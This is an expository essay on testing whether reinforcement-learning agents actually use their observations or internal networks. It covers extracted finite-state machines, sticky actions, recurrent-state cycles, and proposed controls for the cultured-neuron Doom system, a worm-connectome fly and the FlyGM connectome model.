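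Even a machine that had no decision points before pruning, such as the Boxing one, doesn't prove that the network ignores the screen. A state that occurs only once in the recorded game has only one recorded successor, so it can't be a decision point. The recording doesn't show what the network would have done given a different picture at that moment. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the picture and run the network itself, since pruning edits only the machine.

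### Adding randomness

Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions, which make the emulator occasionally repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version in which this happens with a probability of 25% at each step. If a memorised sequence changes action on one step in five, about 5% of its moves will be wrong, and the chance that 100 steps go unaltered is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. An agent that ignores the screen can't correct for this. Sticky actions don't catch every open-loop policy, though. They have no effect on the Freeway agent, because its previous action was also "up".

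In the control tasks, the pruned machines kept decision points that make sense. The CartPole machine mostly alternates between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold, and switches back based on velocity and angle. The Acrobot machine reverses its torque when a link stops rising, which builds up the swing. LunarLander kept over 90% of its decision points, and most of those that the researchers examined depended mainly on the distance to the ground.

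Randomness doesn't always make observations necessary, and some tasks need little feedback anyway. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) moved simulated robots' joints with simple oscillators that received no observations, and the robots performed respectably in five locomotion tasks.

Extraction becomes harder in random environments. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with added randomness, different episodes produced mostly different states, and the machines became too large to analyse. They suggest that the discretisation may be too crude to group equivalent situations together, or that the network may store many nearly fixed sequences and follow whichever best matches its observations.

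More recent methods limit the number of states in advance. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to imitate a recurrent policy's actions while choosing directly among a fixed number of memory states. This avoids the $3^B$ possible codes and allows random transitions between memory states. With only three memory states, the extracted controllers came close to the original policies' performance in several random, partially observable tasks. In one of these, an evasion task with 314,000 environment states, the controller succeeded with probability 0.84 and the original network with probability 0.85.

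These controllers choose each action from both the memory state and the current observation, so a controller with one memory state would be memoryless. Three states can hold at most $\log_2 3\approx1.6$ bits about the past, which is a useful upper limit on how much memory such performance requires. But the researchers chose the number three, and one state might have been enough for some tasks. The second network learns only from observations and actions, so its states needn't correspond to anything in the original network.

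Small controllers aren't always enough. In a harder experiment, where one policy had to handle thousands of variants of an avoidance task, the performance gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. A version of the second network with continuous memory matched the original, so the loss came from the limit on the number of memory states.

### Policies that settle into cycles

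The Bowling machine ends in a loop, much as the recurrent states that Li and colleagues studied settled into cycles. But the researchers' explanation of those cycles suggests that their agents were still using observations of their surroundings.

Once the agent has found a good route, it repeats it, so its observations repeat too. Suppose they have a period of $T$ steps, and each update of the recurrent state shrinks the difference between any two states by at least a factor $\lambda<1$. Two copies of the network that receive the same observations then converge, as in a reservoir with the echo state property, and after $k$ periods

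$$\lVert h_{kT}-h'_{kT}\rVert\le\lambda^{kT}\,\lVert h_0-h'_0\rVert$$

Both copies therefore approach the same loop, which also has period $T$. For the simplified recurrent unit with $u=0.5$, the difference between the copies shrinks to about a millionth of its initial size over a period of 20 steps. Here the observations drive the cycle, and even a state that merely copied the current observation would cycle. A state that counted steps and ignored the screen, as in Bowling, would also cycle, so a cycle alone can't show which input the policy relies on.

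In a more informative experiment, they started a trained network from 100,000 random states and gave every copy the same repeating observations. The copies settled into many different loops, most of which produced the wrong actions for the route. The shrinking must therefore hold only within certain regions of the state space, and the starting state determines which loop the network reaches. Since the observations were identical, the differences in action came from the state. This is evidence that the policy relies on memory, although the agent might never reach many of those random states in normal play.

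Li and colleagues also gave maze agents a state from an already settled loop at the start of an episode. The agents then typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250, which shows that they can use the state's information about the maze. They could still see the cells around them, so the result doesn't show that they could have followed the route without seeing those cells.

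The cycles were less stable in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games where the player must keep reacting to moving enemies or fish. After a disturbance to the recurrent state, the network took much longer to return to a loop, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to observations that don't repeat regularly. To check whether a loop depends on observations, an experimenter could freeze the observation once the agent has settled. If the state keeps cycling and the agent takes the same actions as before, the network can sustain the loop without changes in the observation.

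## Two disputed systems: cultured neurons playing Doom and a worm's wiring in a fly's body

In 2026, two agents raised the question of whether an agent's internal network mattered or the trained software around it produced its behavior alone. One contained living human neurons and played the video game Doom, and the other contained a simulation of a worm's nervous system and walked on a simulated fly's legs. In both, a trained decoder turned the network's activity into actions, so the actions could depend on that activity even if the network had learned nothing and its particular wiring made no difference.

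### From the game to the neurons and back

Cortical Labs, an Australian biotechnology company, posted a video of about 200,000 human neurons on a silicon chip playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the character clumsily wandered corridors and fired weapons, and it often died. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had paired the neurons with a standard learning algorithm (PPO) in connection with a hackathon the company organised with Stanford University.

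DOOM Neuron, a documentation site for Cole's code, describes a loop that runs ten times a second by default:

1. A trained encoder reads the state of the game, including the player's health and the positions of up to five enemies, and optionally the screen. It chooses a pulse frequency (4 to 40 Hz) and a current (1 to 2.5 microamps) for each of eight electrodes.
2. The device, called the CL1, stimulates the neurons through those electrodes.
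3. Software counts the neurons' spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, in eight groups of electrodes. One group consists of the electrodes that deliver the stimulation. The others have names such as "turn left" and "attack".
4. A trained decoder turns the eight counts into scores for 54 combinations of moving, turning and shooting, and the software draws an action from the resulting probabilities.

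The decoder computes the scores $y=Wn$ from the eight spike counts $n$, and a softmax turns the scores into the action probabilities $\pi(k)$. It has $8\times54=432$ weights and no bias. Training can attach any action to any electrode group, whatever the group is called.

The neurons also receive feedback. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, told Scientific American that right moves produced structured, predictable signals and wrong moves produced random noise. The theory is that the neurons change their activity to avoid unpredictable signals. If the neurons themselves learned to play, they learned from this feedback.

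This system is wired in series, because the decoder has no direct path from the game. If the agent responds to an enemy, the information must have passed through the neurons. But the agent could improve in two ways without the neurons learning anything. The decoder could learn a default policy, such as turning and shooting all the time, that scores fairly well whatever is on the screen. Or the encoder could learn to play the game and use the neurons to relay its decisions to the decoder.

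### A default policy without a bias

In the public notes for *doom-neuron*, Cole warns that a multilayer decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it starts to play the game by itself. Cole adds that the random spikes from the company's simulator might have caused this. Random spikes contain no information about the game, so anything the decoder learned from them must have been a default policy.

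For the video, Cole used a linear decoder with its bias fixed at zero so that actions would depend only on the spikes. Cole reports that this prevented much of the learning in the decoder during testing, but recommends checking this result with ablations on the real hardware.

For decoders that have a bias, the DOOM Neuron documentation also recommends monitoring the size of the decoder's weights relative to the bias, because a dominant bias would mean that the neurons contribute little to decisions. A low ratio is a useful warning that the neurons may contribute little, but a high ratio does not show that they contribute much. When the bias is zero, the ratio is infinite whatever the neurons do.

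A decoder can have a default policy even with a bias of zero. Spike counts are never negative, so any active group has a positive average $\bar n_j$, and each action's score splits into two parts:

$$y_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,\bar n_j+\sum_j w_{kj}\,(n_j-\bar n_j)$$

The first sum is constant, so it acts as a bias. Suppose there are only two actions, and one group of electrodes averages 10 spikes per step with a standard deviation of about 3. If the group's weight is 0.3 higher for "turn left" than for "turn right", the score difference averages 3 with a standard deviation of about 1. The agent then turns left about 95% of the time, whatever is happening in the game.

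The varying part isn't all useful either, because neurons also fire at random. For the score difference between two actions, with weights $w$, and a game situation $g$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(w^\top n)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[w^\top n\mid g]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(w^\top n\mid g)\big]$$

Only the first term on the right reflects the game. An experimenter could estimate it by presenting the same saved situations many times and averaging the neurons' responses to each. If it were close to zero, the agent would be following a default policy with some noise.

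### What the zero and random controls can show

Cole's code includes two controls, one that replaces all the spike counts with zeros and one that replaces them with random numbers between 0 and 1. Cole reports "zero learning" with both controls and a noticeable difference with real spikes, but gives no figures.

With the linear decoder, the zero control could not have come out any other way. When every count is zero, every score is zero and the agent chooses among its 54 actions at random. Training can't change this, because the gradient for each weight includes the spike count as a factor:

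$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(a)}{\partial w_{kj}}=\big(\mathbf 1[a=k]-\pi(k)\big)\,n_j$$

When $n_j=0$, the decoder's weights never receive a learning signal. The result would be the same whether the neurons were learning, relaying the encoder's decisions, or just firing steadily enough to support a default policy.

The random control is more informative, because random numbers with a positive average allow a default policy. If agents trained on them learn nothing, a default policy probably can't explain the improvement with real spikes. But the code may make learning from random numbers harder than necessary. It draws new numbers every time it applies the control, apparently including when PPO updates the networks. If so, PPO evaluates each action using different inputs from those that produced it.

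PPO ignores some of the changes that would move an action's probability more than 20% from its original value. With the usual starting weights for a linear layer, the redrawn numbers alone would push roughly a fifth of samples past the relevant limit before any learning took place. This problem doesn't arise with real spikes if the software stores them and reuses them in the update.

The controls also work on a finished agent. DOOM Neuron includes examples that load a saved agent and replace its spikes, but they leave training on, so the decoder can adapt during the test. The software's "watch" mode, which runs without training, would suit an ablation better.

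Even then, the random numbers are on the wrong scale. Real spikes typically total between 5 and 50 per step, while eight random numbers between 0 and 1 total 4 on average. If an agent's spikes normally total 20, the replacement shrinks its score differences to about a fifth. An 88% preference for one action over another would fall to about 60%, so the agent would act more randomly even if its original spikes had contained no information about the game. Using spikes recorded from the same neurons at other moments as the replacement would avoid this.

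### An encoder that plays through the neurons

Neither control can rule out that the component only relays signals computed elsewhere. Removing a relay would also disrupt behavior that depends on those signals, so the disruption doesn't show that the component did the computation.

The encoder's training makes a relay plausible. Gradients can't pass backwards through living neurons, so the encoder learns by trial and error. If $s_t$ is the stimulation that the encoder chose for game state $x_t$, and $A_t$ measures how much better things turned out than expected, the basic update to its weights $\theta$ is proportional to

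$$A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(s_t\mid x_t)$$

This makes a given stimulation more likely if good results followed it. The method works as long as the same stimulation tends to produce the same response. Cole also set the training to favour consistent stimulation, which would help a relay.

Suppose that stimulating one electrode makes group A fire an average of 10 times per step and group B an average of 2 times, and that stimulating another electrode does the reverse. The encoder could learn to use the first electrode when an enemy is on the left and the second when it is on the right. The decoder would only have to compare the two groups' spike counts. If the counts follow Poisson distributions, it would choose the correct side on more than 99% of steps. The neurons respond the same way throughout training, so they learn nothing, yet replacing their spikes would ruin the agent's play.

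Cole offers two replies. The first is that living neurons have internal states that depend on earlier stimulation, and the same pulse can produce different spikes at different points in training. This is a good reason to expect them to differ from a telephone line. But the untrained networks in reservoir computing also have a state that depends on past inputs, even though they learn nothing.

The other reply is that reward kept improving in tests after Cole froze the encoder's weights. This is the most relevant evidence so far, because an encoder that has stopped learning can't be the source of further improvement. But Cole doesn't say whether the decoder was also frozen, and by default it keeps learning. There are no published figures for the size of the improvement or the number of cultures.

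Scientific American reports that the combined system outperformed the algorithm on its own, and suggests that the neurons therefore contributed to the learning. This would be surprising and important if the algorithm was a conventional PPO agent with direct access to the game. But if it was the same software with the spikes removed, the zero-bias decoder could only have acted at random and would have been easy to beat. The article gives no scores and doesn't describe the comparison.

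The company's claims about the quality of play are modest. In the video, Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs says the neurons play "a lot like a beginner" (Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). Buntz also quotes a comment in Cole's code that the CL1 device "performs NO computation". The comment means that the encoder and decoder run on a separate computer, and does not describe what the neurons do.

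### The 601-episode rerun

A few days later, the magazine R&D World tried the controls itself. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, describes 451 episodes on a rented graphics processor, with 15 random seeds, and another 150 on a MacBook. The lowest possible score was −1,000, and Buntz counted any score above −600 as a breakthrough. These are the results from the 451 episodes:

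| Spike input | Episodes above −600 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 27% | −100 |
| Random | 7% | −330 |
| Zero | 8% | −380 |

On the MacBook, an agent with the intact signal scored +160, the only positive score in the experiment, and no agent with random input scored above −600. No agent killed an enemy, so the score differences came from surviving longer and collecting other rewards.

Buntz concluded that the system was not simply a software policy that ignored its input, but acknowledged that the test couldn't show whether living neurons learn, because it didn't use any. With a zero-bias decoder, however, the zero control doesn't establish even the conclusion about the software, because it would also eliminate a default policy based on average spike counts.

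Buntz doesn't explain where the "intact" spikes came from when there were no neurons, but the obvious source is Cortical Labs' simulator. According to *cl*, the documentation for the company's programming interface, the simulator generates random data unless the user supplies a recording. Cole also describes its spikes as random.

The simulator's design makes it unlikely that those spikes responded to the game. According to Cortical Labs' download page for the package, an early version plays back a temporary 60-second recording of random spikes by default. A recording can't react to stimulation. According to the company's newer documentation, users can write their own spike sources, but a source ignores stimulation unless its author programs a response. The built-in random source presumably ignores it too.

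If Buntz used the default settings, the intact signal contained no information about the game. If this inference is correct, the experiment compared three equally uninformative inputs.

Did those inputs differ only in scale? The early simulator's settings allow a rough estimate. It takes 25,000 samples a second from each electrode and treats the highest 0.005% as spikes, which is about 0.125 spikes per electrode in a tenth of a second. Cole's eight groups contain 31 electrodes altogether. Assuming that the spikes are independent, the decoder's inputs would be:

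| | Simulated "intact" spikes | Random control | Zero control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total per step | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Possible values for each group | Whole numbers | Between 0 and 1 | 0 |

The intact and random inputs have nearly the same average, so a difference in average size can't explain why 27% of episodes passed the threshold with one and 7% with the other. The simulated spikes vary more, which changes how erratically the agent acts and makes the decoder's updates larger. The possible fault in the random control could also have slowed learning, or Buntz may have used a custom source that did respond to stimulation.

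The agents may not have learned at all, in which case the experiment would have compared untrained agents. The default settings update the networks every 2,048 steps, so ten episodes would include an update only if they averaged more than about 205 steps, or 20 seconds of play at ten steps a second. Buntz doesn't report the length of the episodes or whether these settings were changed.

The gap between 27% and 7% could also be due to chance. The 451 episodes were probably split into about 150 for each input, ten for each seed. If the episodes were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 12 to 28 percentage points. But Buntz reports that results depended heavily on the seed: some seeds improved quickly, and others made no progress in any of their ten episodes. In the extreme case, where all ten episodes of a seed had the same outcome, the percentages would correspond to four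 successful seeds out of 15 and one out of 15. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Wherever the spikes in the intact setting came from, the rerun can't support the claim that neurons learned to play. If the spikes carried information about the game, software produced them and was enough to cause the difference. If they carried none, something other than information caused it. A simple follow-up would run the intact setting twice, once as before and once with the stimulation disconnected from the simulator. If the success rate were the same in both, that would show that the information in the spikes wasn't responsible.

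### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In the other disputed system, a team of neuroscientists connected a simulated nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fruit fly body. They called the result a "digital sphinx" and built it to warn that realistic behaviour doesn't prove that a model of an animal's brain is realistic.

The worm's network has 302 neurons. The researchers set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in a published wiring diagram, or connectome, and its sign from the chemical that the sending neuron releases. They didn't train the connections. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body reached the worm's 82 sensory neurons through a random, untrained projection, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or smell.

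A trained decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs. The researchers used PPO to train the decoder to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies. The simulated fly walked with natural joint angles and leg coordination.

The worm's neurons were active in regular cycles while the fly walked. The researchers attribute these cycles to the sensors, since signals from stepping legs are themselves cyclic. The rhythm could therefore come from the agent's observations rather than from the worm's network, as could the loops that recurrent states settled into in mazes.

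The researchers argue that the worm's connectome acts as a generic recurrent network and that a randomly connected one would do equally well, because all the learning takes place in the decoder. This is plausible because untrained recurrent networks worked well in the car-racing game. However, the researchers don't report training a decoder on a random network. They also don't score walking quality numerically, which such a comparison would need.

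The sphinx shows that an agent can walk like a fly without having anything like a fly's brain, but not that the worm's wiring is no better than random wiring. Worms move by sending waves along their bodies, and a network suited to that might have some general advantage for rhythmic movement. I doubt the advantage would be large with such a powerful decoder, but only the missing control could rule it out.

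It is also uncertain how much the walking depends on the worm's neurons. The decoder is part of a larger network that imitates target movements, and it isn't clear from the published description whether target information can reach the decoder without passing through the worm's neurons. If it can, the decoder might produce much of the walking from the target alone. Holding the worm's motor neurons at their average activity would show whether the decoder does this.

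### A fly connectome that beat rewired copies

A different study from 2026 did compare a connectome with random networks, and the connectome won. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain to control a simulated fly. Their controller, FlyGM, first compresses 1,253 sensory inputs to 32 numbers and passes them to the brain's input neurons. Each neuron has a state of 32 numbers, which it updates using the states of the neurons that connect to it:

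$$M_t=W H_t,\qquad H_{t+1}[v]=f\big(M_t[v],\,\eta_v\big)$$

$H_t$ contains the states of all the neurons, and $W$ contains the fixed connection strengths from the connectome. The function $f$ is a trained network that all the neurons share, and $\eta_v$ is a set of trained numbers describing neuron $v$. A trained decoder turns the states of the output neurons into 59 control signals. Training therefore shapes far more of FlyGM's network than of the sphinx's.

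Jin and colleagues trained FlyGM to imitate an existing controller, then improved it with PPO. They trained three alternatives the same way. The first was a rewired connectome, in which they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. The second was a random graph with the same total numbers of neurons and connections. The third was an ordinary multilayer network with more parameters than FlyGM.

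The table gives the average error, in degrees, in the angle of the fly's body as the fly walks straight or turns. The fastest turn, 7 radians per second, is slightly more than one full rotation per second.

| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning, 4 rad/s | Turning, 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| FlyGM, all connections equally strong | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
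| Rewired connectome | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Multilayer network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

FlyGM had the real connection strengths, while every connection in the rewired and random graphs had a strength of 1. The second row is therefore the fairer comparison with the rewired connectome, and there the real wiring still has 19% to 37% less error. On the fastest turn, FlyGM's error is 5.3 degrees lower than the rewired connectome's. About half of that difference comes from the wiring and half from the connection strengths.

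Jin and colleagues left connection strengths out of the other graphs because they expected the trained descriptions of the neurons to compensate. But removing the strengths from FlyGM raised its error on the fastest turn from 8.29 to 11.00 degrees, which casts doubt on that expectation. A rewired connectome that kept a realistic mixture of strong and weak connections might also do better.

The random graph's error of 125 degrees is probably due to falling over. A spiking network that Jin and colleagues tested had almost the same error on that turn, 125.73 degrees, because it fell as soon as it started to walk. The other columns are a better guide to how accurately the random graph steers.

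On the fastest turn, the advantage also depends on the trained descriptions. When Jin and colleagues removed them and made all the connections equally strong, the real connectome's error was 13.23 degrees, compared with 13.55 for the rewired one. The standard deviation for the rewired connectome was 0.69, so a gap of 0.32 isn't convincing evidence of a difference. On the easier tasks, the real wiring still did clearly better without the descriptions.

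In another comparison, FlyGM earned an average reward of 334, while the best of five standard graph networks earned 145. This is weaker evidence for the wiring, because memory limits restricted those networks to 4 to 16 numbers per neuron, while FlyGM used 32.

The rewired connectome is a much better control than the random graph because it keeps the heavily connected neurons heavily connected. But shuffling destroys many other features, such as the division between the brain's left and right halves and the number of steps between input and output neurons. FlyGM may benefit from this general layout without using the detailed circuits that a real fly uses to walk. Jin and colleagues also appear to have used only one rewired graph, which could have been unusually good or bad.

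FlyGM and the sphinx don't contradict each other. The rewired connectome also learned to walk, with errors of 8 to 14 degrees, so successful walking alone is weak evidence about the wiring, as the sphinx's builders argue. FlyGM's evidence is how much better it did than the alternatives.

### Controls that would settle each case

| System | Control | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|---|
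| Doom | Replace the spikes with a recording of the same neurons from another session | If the agent plays as well as before, it has a default policy |
| Doom | Replace the neurons with software that responds to each pulse in a fixed way, and train a new encoder and decoder | If the new agent learns as well, a relay is enough |
| Doom | Freeze the encoder and decoder, then continue with either real or scrambled feedback | If play improves more with real feedback, the neurons are learning |
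| Digital sphinx | Hold the motor neurons at their average activity | If the fly still walks, the decoder isn't relying on the worm's network |
| Digital sphinx | Train new decoders on random networks of the same size, density and connection strength | If the fly walks as well, the worm's wiring has no special advantage |
| FlyGM | Train on many rewired connectomes that keep the mixture of connection strengths | If FlyGM still does better, the arrangement of the connections matters |
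| FlyGM | Shuffle connections only between neurons of the same classes | If the error stays the same, the general layout is enough |

The software relay for Doom would need no neurons, and Cortical Labs' simulator already supports it. An example in the company's documentation responds to each pulse with a spike on the same electrode. That example would need a small change because all eight stimulated electrodes belong to one group in Cole's system, so the decoder would receive only their total. With a single input and no bias, the decoder would rank the same action highest whenever there were any spikes. Sending the response from each stimulated electrode to a different group would give the encoder eight separate signals.

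The feedback test is the only one in the table that could show learning in the neurons themselves. The experimenter could scramble the feedback by giving each culture in that group the signals recorded during another culture's session. Both groups would then receive the same kinds and amounts of stimulation, but only the real feedback would depend on the culture's own play. The experimenter should assign cultures to real or scrambled feedback at random and treat each culture as one data point, however many episodes it plays.
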